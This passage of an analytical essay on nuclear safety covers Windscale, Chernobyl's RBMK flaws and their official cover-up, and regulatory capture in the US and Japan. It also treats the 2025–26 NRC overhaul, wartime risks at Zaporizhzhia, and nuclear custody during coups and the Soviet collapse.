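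Petrov was an engineer who only occasionally stood watch, and he knew the system's weaknesses. A less knowledgeable officer might have passed the warning on as real. It is much less certain that this would have led to war. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited to see whether radar confirmed the attack. Podvig's summary on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces describes Soviet plans that relied first on striking back after an attack and later on launching while under attack. A satellite warning alone was therefore probably not enough for a launch order.

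Rowan notes that in every known near miss, the people involved held back, sometimes against the rules. That is encouraging, but the warnings in these cases were all false, so it was always right to disbelieve them.

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 hit Fukushima Daini, about seven miles south of Daiichi, and knocked out the seawater pumps that carried away decay heat from three of its four reactors. One off-site power line still worked, so the control rooms kept their lights and instruments, and the crews could keep adding water to the reactors.

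The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, had his staff find out which pumps they could save, and sent for replacement motors and cable. About 200 people laid more than five miles of heavy cable, largely by hand, in little more than a day. When pressure began to rise faster at Unit 1 than at Unit 2, Masuda changed the plan to put Unit 1 first. Workers restored its cooling on 14 March, and by the next morning all four reactors were in cold shutdown, with no damage to the fuel.

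The staff at Daiichi had no such chance, because they lost nearly all their power and, at some units, their instruments. Skill was enough at Daini only because one power line had survived. Masuda's crews also had three days to act, while Petrov had minutes.

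## Schedules, secrecy and weak regulators

At Minot and Peach Bottom, crews let standards slip and their superiors ignored it. Governments can also push standards down, even without a war or a coup. This happens when a state or a company sets a target, secrecy or loyalty hides the warning signs, and the overseer lacks the independence to object.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Fans blew air past uranium fuel in a huge block of graphite, and the warm air left through a tall chimney. In 1954 the Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Its designers wanted tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and wanted it soon because a ban on weapons tests looked likely. Daxue Sun writes that the reactors, designed only for plutonium, began to behave unpredictably, with sudden jumps in temperature, but the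 staff still delivered the tritium on a very tight schedule. To make it, they loaded cartridges of a lithium and magnesium alloy, which burns easily.

The fire started during maintenance. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy, and the operators released this energy from time to time by heating the reactor. On 8 October 1957 they thought the graphite was cooling too early and heated it a second time. Their thermometers were placed for normal running and missed the hottest part, and they had no proper manual for the procedure. Two days later they found fuel burning. They tried carbon dioxide, but it did not put the fire out. On 11 October they pumped in water, at some risk of an explosion, and shut off the air, and the fire went out.

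Radioactive iodine from the Windscale reactor drifted over nearby farmland. The authorities confiscated and destroyed milk from 200 square miles of countryside (Flynn, 2023, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*). Later estimates put the eventual toll at about 100 fatal cancers, though studies of actual cases suggest fewer.

The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament on 8 November that the accident had happened during routine maintenance, with no special experiment for civil or military purposes (Hansard, 1957). The heating was routine maintenance, but the tritium cartridges were not part of the original design. The inquiry thought that a can of uranium had probably failed first, while others have suspected the cartridges. The bomb timetable may have mattered most indirectly, by making it very hard to stop and study a malfunctioning reactor.

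William Penney, who ran Britain's weapons laboratory, led the inquiry and finished it within the month. Macmillan published what he called "a less technical version" and withheld the original, which stayed secret until 1988. He was trying to get the Americans to change a law that had blocked the sharing of weapons secrets since 1946, and he withheld the report because he feared that the accident would harm nuclear relations with the United States, according to Wikipedia's *Windscale fire*. On the day of his statement Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, and in 1958 the Americans agreed to share. The government had also covered up a leak of strontium-90 from the site earlier in 1957.

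One member of Parliament, Harold Davies, asked for a completely independent committee to investigate such accidents. Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked, in one way or another, for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. He had therefore asked Alexander Fleck, an outsider with general scientific knowledge, to chair three further committees. In any country with a small nuclear industry, the people who know enough to judge an accident usually work for the organisation that had it.

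Another member, Alfred Robens, was concerned about exports and wanted assurance that British power stations could not have such an accident. Macmillan told him that this military installation had "no connection whatever" with them. He was mostly right about the engineering. The new stations used carbon dioxide instead of air to cool the reactors, and their graphite ran hotter, so it stored less energy. But misplaced thermometers and missing instructions can also occur at other types of reactor.

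### How Chernobyl got its reactors

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were a type called the RBMK. Bastien, in *RBMK reactors*, writes that the type was originally meant to make plutonium for the military, and that it suited this purpose because it could be refuelled while running. In *RBMK Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, traces the type to small power reactors and says only that some Soviet plutonium reactors were similar.

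The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and was also in charge of designing the RBMK. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints a study of the decisions that followed, written by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. In 1966 the government planned to add 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, two-thirds of it from RBMKs. Planners then compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, and the RBMK came out worst on engineering and cost. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK nine months later because its equipment was easier to get.

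One dangerous feature of the RBMK was that steam could strengthen the nuclear reaction. Unlike most water-cooled reactors, it used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mostly absorbed them, so fewer were absorbed when the water turned to steam. Extra absorbers in a new core offset this, but operators removed them as the fuel aged to get more energy from it. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the measured effect of steam on reactivity was slightly negative with 211 absorbers in place and strongly positive with 32. If a reactor in that state lost all its water, it would gain four or five times the reactivity needed to make it prompt critical.

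The second fault was in the control rods. A length of graphite hung below each one, and when the rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began its 18-second descent to full insertion, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction there for the first few seconds.

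### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel at the first Leningrad unit broke apart and the plant released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Shteynberg's commission found that experts in the weapons ministry had understood by May 1976 that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The other RBMKs did not get one until after the Chernobyl accident, and nobody told their operators what had really happened at Leningrad.

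The fault in the rods was discovered in late 1983, during the start-up of a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and thought further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told every RBMK plant that he planned to limit how many of the 211 rods could be fully withdrawn at once, but the limit never entered the operating rules. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

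Only the first of these is a plain case of secrecy. The second warning reached the plants and was then lost, much as the engineers' memo was at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, in a company with no state secrets to protect. But Soviet secrecy did rule out warnings from outsiders. Michelson could work out the American problem and write to the regulator, whereas nobody outside a few Soviet institutes knew enough about the RBMK to try.

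### What the operators did and what they knew

Chernobyl's Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test that should have been done first. The test was meant to show that, in a power cut, the slowing turbine could power the pumps until diesel generators took over. Earlier trials at the station had failed. Staff planned another for the afternoon of 25 April 1986, during a shutdown, but the regional grid controller asked for more electricity, so they delayed the test for about nine hours and kept the reactor at half power.

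Just after midnight the power fell almost to nothing, for reasons that are still unclear. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the crew had to pull out nearly all the control rods to bring the power back. They reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, but went ahead with the test.

The rules at Chernobyl required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The operators believed this margin kept the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time, and no alarm sounded when the margin was too small. A later calculation from the plant's records put the margin at 8 rods. According to research after the accident, with 7 rods the shutdown system would have strengthened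 the reaction for the first eight seconds of its operation.

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. An operator pressed the emergency button 36 seconds later. The power alarms came on within three seconds, and six seconds after that a signal indicated that fuel channels had burst.

### The official account changes

Five days after the Chernobyl accident, V. P. Volkov, who studied reactor safety at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design had caused the accident, not the operators. He soon wrote to the country's leaders too. In June Aleksandrov, whose institute had been the reactor's scientific manager, chaired two meetings of an official scientific council. The discussion there attributed the accident entirely to staff errors.

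That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the staff had committed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which the advisory group and the Soviet experts prepared together, largely accepted this. The group later admitted that it had found the Soviet account plausible and had not looked for another explanation. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the surge from the effect of steam alone, and they were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

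| Soviet account, 1986 | Advisory group, 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running for long below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| A mistake by an operator made the power collapse | There may have been no mistake |
| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules required this at low power, and the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor sooner |
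| The crew broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow it, and it did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for 11 hours was careless |
| The crew had too few rods in the core | True, and much more dangerous than they knew |

Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government announced changes to every RBMK reactor, including more neutron absorbers and a new limit on withdrawing control rods. It acted as if the reactor's design was also at fault, since operator error alone would hardly have required these changes.

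In the revision, the group still thought it reprehensible that the crew had changed the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was in the wrong state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, thought the new version was still unfair. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its claim that the high flow of water had made the core boil from the bottom. He had gone to prison over the accident and was hardly neutral, but he had been right about the control rods.

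Until 1984 the Soviet committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the weapons ministry. The committee approved Unit 4's safety report in 1975, although the design broke the country's own rules and the report did not list the violations. The advisory group found that the later regulatory system was not independent either, and concluded that safety needs a strong, well-funded regulator with the power to resist "the inevitable pressures to meet production goals".

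### One agency to promote and protect

The American Atomic Energy Commission had some of the same weakness, and in 1956 its duties to promote nuclear power and protect the public conflicted. A group of companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's panel of independent experts reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission withheld the report and issued a construction permit. In 1957 Congress responded by establishing the panel in law as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications.

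Trade unions fought the permit for Fermi 1 up to the Supreme Court and lost. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the experts who had raised doubts ten years earlier had been worried about something else, so the accident doesn't prove them right. But the commission had restricted who could read those doubts because it wanted the reactor built.

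In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and both reactor development and the weapons plants to another agency, which became the Department of Energy in 1977. Civil reactors now had a safety regulator separate from the agency promoting them, but the agency running the weapons plants was still responsible for overseeing their safety.

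### Regulatory capture and Japan

A regulator can be legally separate from the firms it oversees and still serve their interests, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has a great deal at stake in each decision and will pay lawyers and lobbyists to influence it, while each member of the public usually gains too little to justify lobbying. The regulator also needs the company's data, and the regulator's staff may hope to work for the company later. Even without bribes, they may gradually come to see problems as the company does.

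Stigler had in mind rules that shut out competitors, such as licences to run a trucking business. Safety rules mostly cost the industry money, so a captured safety regulator tends to leave rules unwritten or unenforced. This kind of capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who honestly thinks a risk is small will also do nothing about it.

Japan before 2011 is one of the clearest cases of a weak regulator. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2010 the government planned to get about half the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. Officials moved between the ministry and the power companies. In 2000 an engineer told regulators that Tokyo Electric, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had falsified inspection records. The regulators gave his name to the company and took two years to make the matter public.

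A Japanese parliamentary commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa investigated the Fukushima accident and in 2012 blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric. The parliamentary commission cited an example from the early 1990s, when Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power, the kind of failure that led to the 2011 meltdowns. The Nuclear Safety Commission told the companies they did not need to prepare, and then asked them to write the justification.

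The safety agency would have been weak even without capture by the industry, because its staff rotated through the ministry every few years and often knew less than the engineers they supervised. Japan set up a new regulator outside the economy ministry in 2012.

Windscale and Chernobyl are limited evidence that weapons and power organisations fail alike, because the body that ran Windscale and the ministry behind Chernobyl's RBMK reactor also made bombs. The similarities could come from those institutional ties. Japan provides separate evidence because it had no weapons programme, yet its power industry still ended up with an official target, hidden records and an overseer that did not object.

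### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a reform of the NRC. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, it told the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The order limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and gave the NRC the same time to rewrite its rules. In June Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said there had been no cause. Another, Annie Caputo, resigned soon afterwards. The chairman in late 2026 is Ho Nieh, who worked for the NRC for many years and then for a company that runs reactors.

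The rewriting covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh dated 18 September and published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The NRC has also reorganised itself and revised its inspection and security programmes. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a single licensing proposal of 553 pages. On 30 October the NRC finalised a rule on contested hearings, in which opponents can challenge a licence. Newsroom America reports that the rule is meant to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months.

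Some reactor projects now begin outside the commission's oversight. A second order of May 2025 told the Department of Energy to approve test reactors itself and set a goal of having at least three running by 4 July 2026. That date was the country's 250th anniversary and was not based on how long the engineering would take. An NRC rule of October 2026 then made it easier to turn such projects into commercial ones. It lets a company use the safety case that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) has already accepted for a demonstration reactor.

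According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The second check formally remains, but its effectiveness will depend on whether NRC staff feel free to disagree with another department's approval. The Department of Energy develops reactors and is responsible for the weapons plants, so its new role partly restores the combination of development and regulation that Congress ended in 1974.

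Officials give demand for electricity as one reason for hurrying. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that Nieh said in June that fast-growing power needs require regulators to license reactors more quickly. One of the 2025 orders, Order 14300, lists artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear power could supply. Another order of the same day provides for treating some AI data centres linked to Department of Energy sites as critical defence facilities. That gives a civil power project a military reason for urgency, as the bomb did at Windscale, though the pressure is much milder.

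### The reformers' case and the critics' case

Reformers argue that overcautious regulation does harm by preventing reactors from being built. Countries without reactors usually burn more coal and gas, whose smoke kills people every year even without an accident. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. A regulator is blamed for a nuclear accident but not for deaths from the coal and gas burned instead, so it will tend to be too cautious. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million work hours to get one design through the NRC. If a review costs that much, safer new designs may lose out to old ones that already have licences.

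The president's view has wider support. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The letter of September 2026, though critical, also supports efficient regulation. But the reformers probably overstate what changes to licensing can fix. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished about seven years late and at more than double the original budget, mostly because of construction problems.

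Both sides have a good argument in the dispute over radiation doses. American rules have long required plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are well within the legal limit. Reformers object that this requirement has no natural end, since there is nearly always something more a plant could do. Rod Adams raised the same problem about security. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace the requirement with fixed thresholds. The letter raises the concern that the same proposal would let plants average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, ask for higher limits for the public. A fixed threshold would answer the reformers' objection, but it would also remove the reason to reduce doses below it, and it is hard to tell in advance how much of the industry's good record came from that incentive.

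Critics care most about independence. A commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed without a stated cause may hesitate to vote against a reactor that the president wants. Nieh responds in Acharya's report that "independence does not mean isolation". Elected governments are indeed entitled to set a regulator's priorities. The letter also asks whether anyone has studied the combined effect of so many changes. Even if each is reasonable alone, together they could weaken several safeguards. The letter asks for the formal dissents that NRC staff have filed, which is sensible given what happened to Volkov's letter.

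The latest change affects the advisory committee that Congress wrote into law after the dispute over Fermi 1. In July, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Democrats were objecting to a bill that would scale the committee down. On 12 November the NRC announced a rule that concentrates the committee's reviews on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support. Expert review of the tenth copy of a familiar design would add little, but if the NRC decides which designs count as novel, it will be choosing when to get a second opinion while working to an 18-month deadline.

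## War, coups and the collapse of states

An invasion, a coup or the end of a state can make a nuclear site unsafe in days, whereas production targets and weak regulators usually take years. The site can be cut off from what it needs, which is more of a danger for power plants, or its staff can be left unsure whose orders to follow, which is more of a danger for weapons.

### The occupation of Zaporizhzhia

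The Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022, after fighting that set a training building on fire, and it has been on or near the front line ever since. Its Ukrainian staff kept working, but within days Ukraine told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the managers needed the Russian commander's approval even for technical decisions. That autumn a Russian patrol detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, for several days, and President Putin decreed that the plant was Russian state property. Workers came under pressure to sign contracts with the new Russian operator, and from February 2024 it shut out those who had refused.

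The last reactor stopped supplying electricity in September 2022. All six are now in cold shutdown, meaning the chain reaction has stopped and the water around the fuel is well below boiling point.

Two states claim to regulate the plant. Ukraine's inspectorate issued the existing licence, and in June 2025 its Russian counterpart inspected Units 1 and 2 in order to issue new licences, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). The agency lists seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime, including undamaged buildings, reliable outside power and staff who can make decisions without undue pressure. In the summer of 2025 it judged six of them wholly or partly compromised. Each control room had at least three authorised operators, but the plant struggled to recruit near the front, staff were under continued stress, and maintenance was less thorough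 than normal.

Conditions for staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant got worse in 2026. In July drones hit homes, shops and the hospital in Enerhodar, where many of them live. On 15 July a drone killed the chief engineer, Alexander Yakovlev, and his driver at the edge of the site. World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) attributes this account to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

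### Why a shut-down plant needs power, water and staff

Each reactor at Zaporizhzhia was built to produce about 3,000 megawatts of heat. Four years after shutdown, the decay heat formula gives roughly 0.2 megawatts per reactor, enough to boil away about eight tonnes of water a day. The crew could probably go many days without any power before fuel was in danger. But the fuel in the reactors still needs cooling, as does the used fuel in the storage pools. UN News (2025) reported the IAEA's view that the fuel could still melt if all power failed and nobody restored it in time.

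In September 2026 the site was using 11 megawatts of electricity, several times the heat its six cores give off. Pumps need only part of this. The rest powers systems such as instruments, ventilation, lighting and water treatment, which a plant needs whether or not it is generating.

In June 2023, the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro gave way and the reservoir beside the plant drained. The operators drilled 11 wells, which together supply about 250 cubic metres of water an hour to the ponds that now cool the reactors. That is enough in cold shutdown but far too little to run a reactor.

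The IAEA's 2025 report describes a less obvious way in which the plant's electricity supply depended on water. The level of its large cooling pond fell by 57 centimetres that summer. If the water in the channel leading from the pond dropped below 12 metres, the pumps that cool the main transformers would stop, and the plant would lose its normal way of bringing in outside power. Engineers noticed this in time, and the operators built a small dam across the channel to keep the level up. This dependence is an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity.

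### Twenty-eight losses of outside power

Ten high-voltage lines connected the plant to the grid before the war, but only one did in late 2026. When that line fails, on-site diesel generators have to take over.

This happened nine times in the first 40 months of the war and 19 times in the next 17 months. The table lists five of these losses. The earlier entries come from the IAEA's 2025 report, Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP* and the IAEA's *Update 348*.

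| Outside power lost | Duration | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | Almost 4 hours | Debris from an intercepted drone tripped a substation whose staff were taking shelter |
| 23 September 2025 | One month | Repairs had to wait for a local ceasefire |
| 26 April 2026 | About 1 hour | The main line had already been out since March |
| 20 August 2026 | 18 days | Fighting north of the Dnipro cut the only remaining line |
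| 25 November 2026 | Nearly 11 days | The same line failed again, in freezing weather |

According to the Hoover Institution essay, Fukushima's designers assumed that power could be restored within a few hours. Emergency generators at all nuclear plants are meant to cover roughly this kind of temporary outage. In a war, the fighting that cuts the power line also keeps repair crews away, blocks fuel deliveries and wears down the operators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

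The outage of August 2026 came closest to exhausting the backups. A year earlier the plant had reported enough diesel for about 20 days. On 28 August, eight days into the outage, it reported enough for about ten, the regulatory minimum, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Military activity had delayed a delivery planned for May. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without more fuel or a repaired line the plant could face a station blackout, the loss of both outside and emergency power, in about ten days. The Russian operator replied that it had enough fuel but that shelling of the roads made it impossible to bring in more (World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026)). The line came back on 7 September, ten days after the plant's 28 August report.

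In November the crew saved fuel from the start. Four generators came on automatically, and the crew later switched two of them off and stopped heating the site. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes how they also turned off every pump that takes heat out of the reactors and let the water warm slowly before running the pumps again. This was tolerable after four years of decay, but would have led to a meltdown in reactors that had been running the day before.

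Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that ran the plant before the occupation, argues in *Repeated blackouts at the ZNPP accelerate equipment degradation and increase safety risks* (2026) that frequent short runs are wearing out the generators. It blames the occupiers' incompetence and wants its plant back, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. But the IAEA had separately noted that annual maintenance on all the generators was late because spare parts were slow to arrive, though every generator its inspectors saw tested in summer 2025 started on time.

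Zaporizhzhia's safety margins have shrunk in other ways. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour 2026) reports that a drone damaged a turbine on 30 May and that by mid-July more than two-thirds of the radiation monitors around the site appeared to be sending no data. The operators raised the water level in all six fuel pools as a precaution. As of September 2026, the reactors had not lost cooling and no radioactive material had escaped.

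### What the IAEA could and could not do

IAEA staff have lived at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. They inspect equipment, watch tests and publish what they find. Their most useful work has probably been negotiating local ceasefires, nine of them by December 2026. It is hard to think of another body that both armies would have allowed to do this. The seventh ceasefire gave Ukrainian technicians three days to repair the power line after others had cleared mines, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The ninth ended the November outage on 5 December, when the agency was also working with both sides on diesel deliveries, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

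But the agency cannot give orders. Its member states and the UN General Assembly have repeatedly called on Russia to leave the plant, without effect. Russian personnel have kept inspectors out of the western parts of the turbine halls, where the inspectors reported a military presence, and out of the central warehouse since July 2024. The operator has kept inspectors away from the off-site fuel store since March 2025, citing security. Guards have at times prevented staff from talking openly to inspectors.

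The IAEA also declines to say who is responsible for an attack unless it has indisputable proof. This presumably helps it keep talking to both governments, but it leaves the public with two accounts in which each government blames the other.

The historian Lindee (2024) argues in *Homegrown Nuclearity* that an occupied plant is useful partly because nobody can be sure who caused an accident there. An army can threaten a whole region with reactors that its enemy paid for. She cites a wargame of late 2022, with allied military and scientific experts, in which reactors at an occupied plant exploded and uncertainty paralysed the decision-makers. Her point about responsibility has held up well, but her suggestion that power plants are more "usable" than nuclear weapons is more doubtful. A wargame shows only what its players thought possible. A radioactive release would contaminate the occupiers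 first, and at the real plant both governments have now agreed nine times to stop shooting so that workers could repair a cable.

### Chernobyl and other sites

On 14 February 2025 a drone carrying explosives hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that covers the reactor destroyed at Chernobyl in 1986. Ukraine said the drone was Russian, and Russia denied it. The explosion made a hole in the roof, and the insulation smouldered for about three weeks. Firefighters cut hundreds more openings to reach it. Radiation levels outside did not rise. That December an IAEA mission found that the arch had lost its primary safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive dust, though its main structure was sound. The mission recommended humidity control and closer monitoring of corrosion. NucNet reported plans for temporary repairs in 2026, with full restoration only after the war.

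The arch cost about €1.5 billion. Its designers meant it to last a century and planned for tornadoes and earthquakes, but a fairly cheap weapon pierced it in its sixth year of service.

Fighting has also affected plants that were not under military occupation. In August 2025 a Ukrainian drone came down at Russia's Kursk plant and damaged a transformer, and the operators halved the power of one reactor. Early in 2026, attacks on the Ukrainian grid caused power lines to disconnect one after another. One reactor shut down automatically, others reduced power, and the Chernobyl site ran on diesel generators for about an hour, according to the IAEA's *Update 339*. In such a case the attackers may not have been aiming at a nuclear site.

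Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, mainly places that enriched or processed uranium. The IAEA detected no rise in radiation outside the sites. Uranium that has never been in a reactor gives off practically no decay heat, so a bombed enrichment plant does not need power to stay cool. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was much more worried about Bushehr, Iran's working power reactor, which the attackers did not strike. He told the UN Security Council that a loss of outside power there could lead to a meltdown.

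The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, protects nuclear power stations from attack unless they give regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only way to end that support.

### Three coups

Nobody has fought a long war around a store of nuclear weapons. The documented crises are mostly about custody and authority.

On 22 April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device at Reggane, in the Algerian desert, for an upcoming test. It exploded the device on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing, and the yield was less than a kiloton, well below what the designers had planned. The reason for the timing is less well documented, but many writers infer that the government hurried the test to keep the device away from the rebels.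 According to one account, which the French strategist Bruno Tertrais discusses in his study of the episode, a rebel general asked the officer in charge of the site not to set it off. However, the test device was far from being a usable weapon, and there is little sign of a serious attempt to take it.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 disrupted control of the country's entire nuclear arsenal. On 18 August the plotters confronted Mikhail Gorbachev at his villa in Crimea and cut his communications, including the briefcase through which a Soviet president would authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff had the third. For about three days Gorbachev, still the lawful leader, could not have ordered a launch or forbidden one.

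Whether the plotters could have launched any missiles can only be inferred. The briefcases only transmitted permission to launch, so other officers would have had to cooperate. Some senior commanders later said they had agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. That is reassuring if true, but they said it after the coup had failed, when they had good reason to say they had opposed it.

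In July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Outside analysts believed the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base, although the US government does not confirm this. Some of the tanker aircraft that refuelled the rebels' jets had flown from Incirlik. The Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, closed its airspace and cut off its outside electricity for about a week.

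The Americans at Incirlik used generators too, but bombs don't overheat, so a week without mains power was mostly a nuisance. The serious risk was that armed men from either Turkish faction might try to enter the part of the base where American troops guarded the weapons.

### The arsenal in four countries

The Soviet Union's breakup in December 1991 left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads and Kazakhstan about 1,400, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Moscow kept the launch codes, but Ukraine had the bases and most of the troops. Ukraine wanted those troops to swear loyalty to the new state, so an officer guarding warheads in 1992 might have been asked to serve a government that did not control the codes.

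Trains had taken the smaller battlefield weapons to Russia by May 1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. The United States helped fund the removals through a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Hoover Institution essay lists this programme among the successes of nuclear diplomacy.

There is no confirmed case of a missing warhead, but no outsider has checked the Soviet inventory. Thieves did take smaller amounts of nuclear material. In 1994, for example, police in Prague seized nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium that probably came from Russia.

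The same collapse left power reactors in new countries. Lithuania inherited two very large RBMKs at Ignalina but had no nuclear regulator, so it set one up in October 1991 and relied heavily on Swedish help. Unlike warheads, the reactors could not be shipped away. Ignalina's second reactor ran until the end of 2009, and Chernobyl's last one until 2000.

### What each depends on

The Soviet break-up is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two sectors, because one political shock hit both at once. Governments dealt with the weapons by moving them to a place with a working chain of command. They could not move the reactors, so they had to build a regulator, a trained workforce, a grid and a budget to support them, which took much longer.

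The argument for shared failure modes rests partly on the premise that a government can change or collapse faster than anyone can make its nuclear material safe. This is plainly true of reactors, whose fuel needs looking after for years, but for weapons it depends on the circumstances. When the Soviet Union broke up, its battlefield nuclear weapons were out of the republics other than Russia within five months, which was quick for a disintegrating state but slow compared with a three-day coup.

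Disputed authority also affects the two sectors differently. Two governments claim the Zaporizhzhia plant, but its operators have kept the fuel cool throughout because both governments want that and the job is the same whoever gives the orders. A dispute over who may order the use of a nuclear weapon is dangerous even if the weapon is in perfect condition.

The contrast is not complete. In 1993 Russian officials claimed that warheads in Ukraine were becoming unsafe because they were not being properly maintained. Ukraine suspected that the claim was meant to put pressure on it, but warheads do need specialists, and most of them were in Russia. A plant can also suffer from divided authority. Rosatom says that the more powerful of the two lines that recently supplied the Zaporizhzhia plant was repaired in June 2026 and needs only Ukraine's cooperation to restart. In November the IAEA was still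 asking for an agreement on repairs to the line and its substation.

### Testing the Hoover prediction

In 2012 Drell, Shultz and Andreasen predicted that nuclear risks would grow as the technology spread to unstable regions. War has made some reactors more dangerous since then. Grossi told the IAEA's board in early 2026 that the conflict in Ukraine posed "the world's biggest threat to nuclear safety" (IAEA).

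The reactors at Zaporizhzhia entered service between 1985 and 1996. When the first one started, the region was stable and the site was deep inside the Soviet Union. By the time Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine had decades of experience with reactors, and Russia had one of the world's oldest nuclear industries. A reactor can run for 60 years, and nobody can predict which regions will stay stable for that long.

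Two newcomers to nuclear power, the United Arab Emirates and Belarus, started their first power reactors in 2020. Neither has had a serious accident, but a few years of operation in two countries is too short a record for firm conclusions. In 2017, before the Emirates' plant opened, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed to have fired a missile at it, which the Emirates denied.

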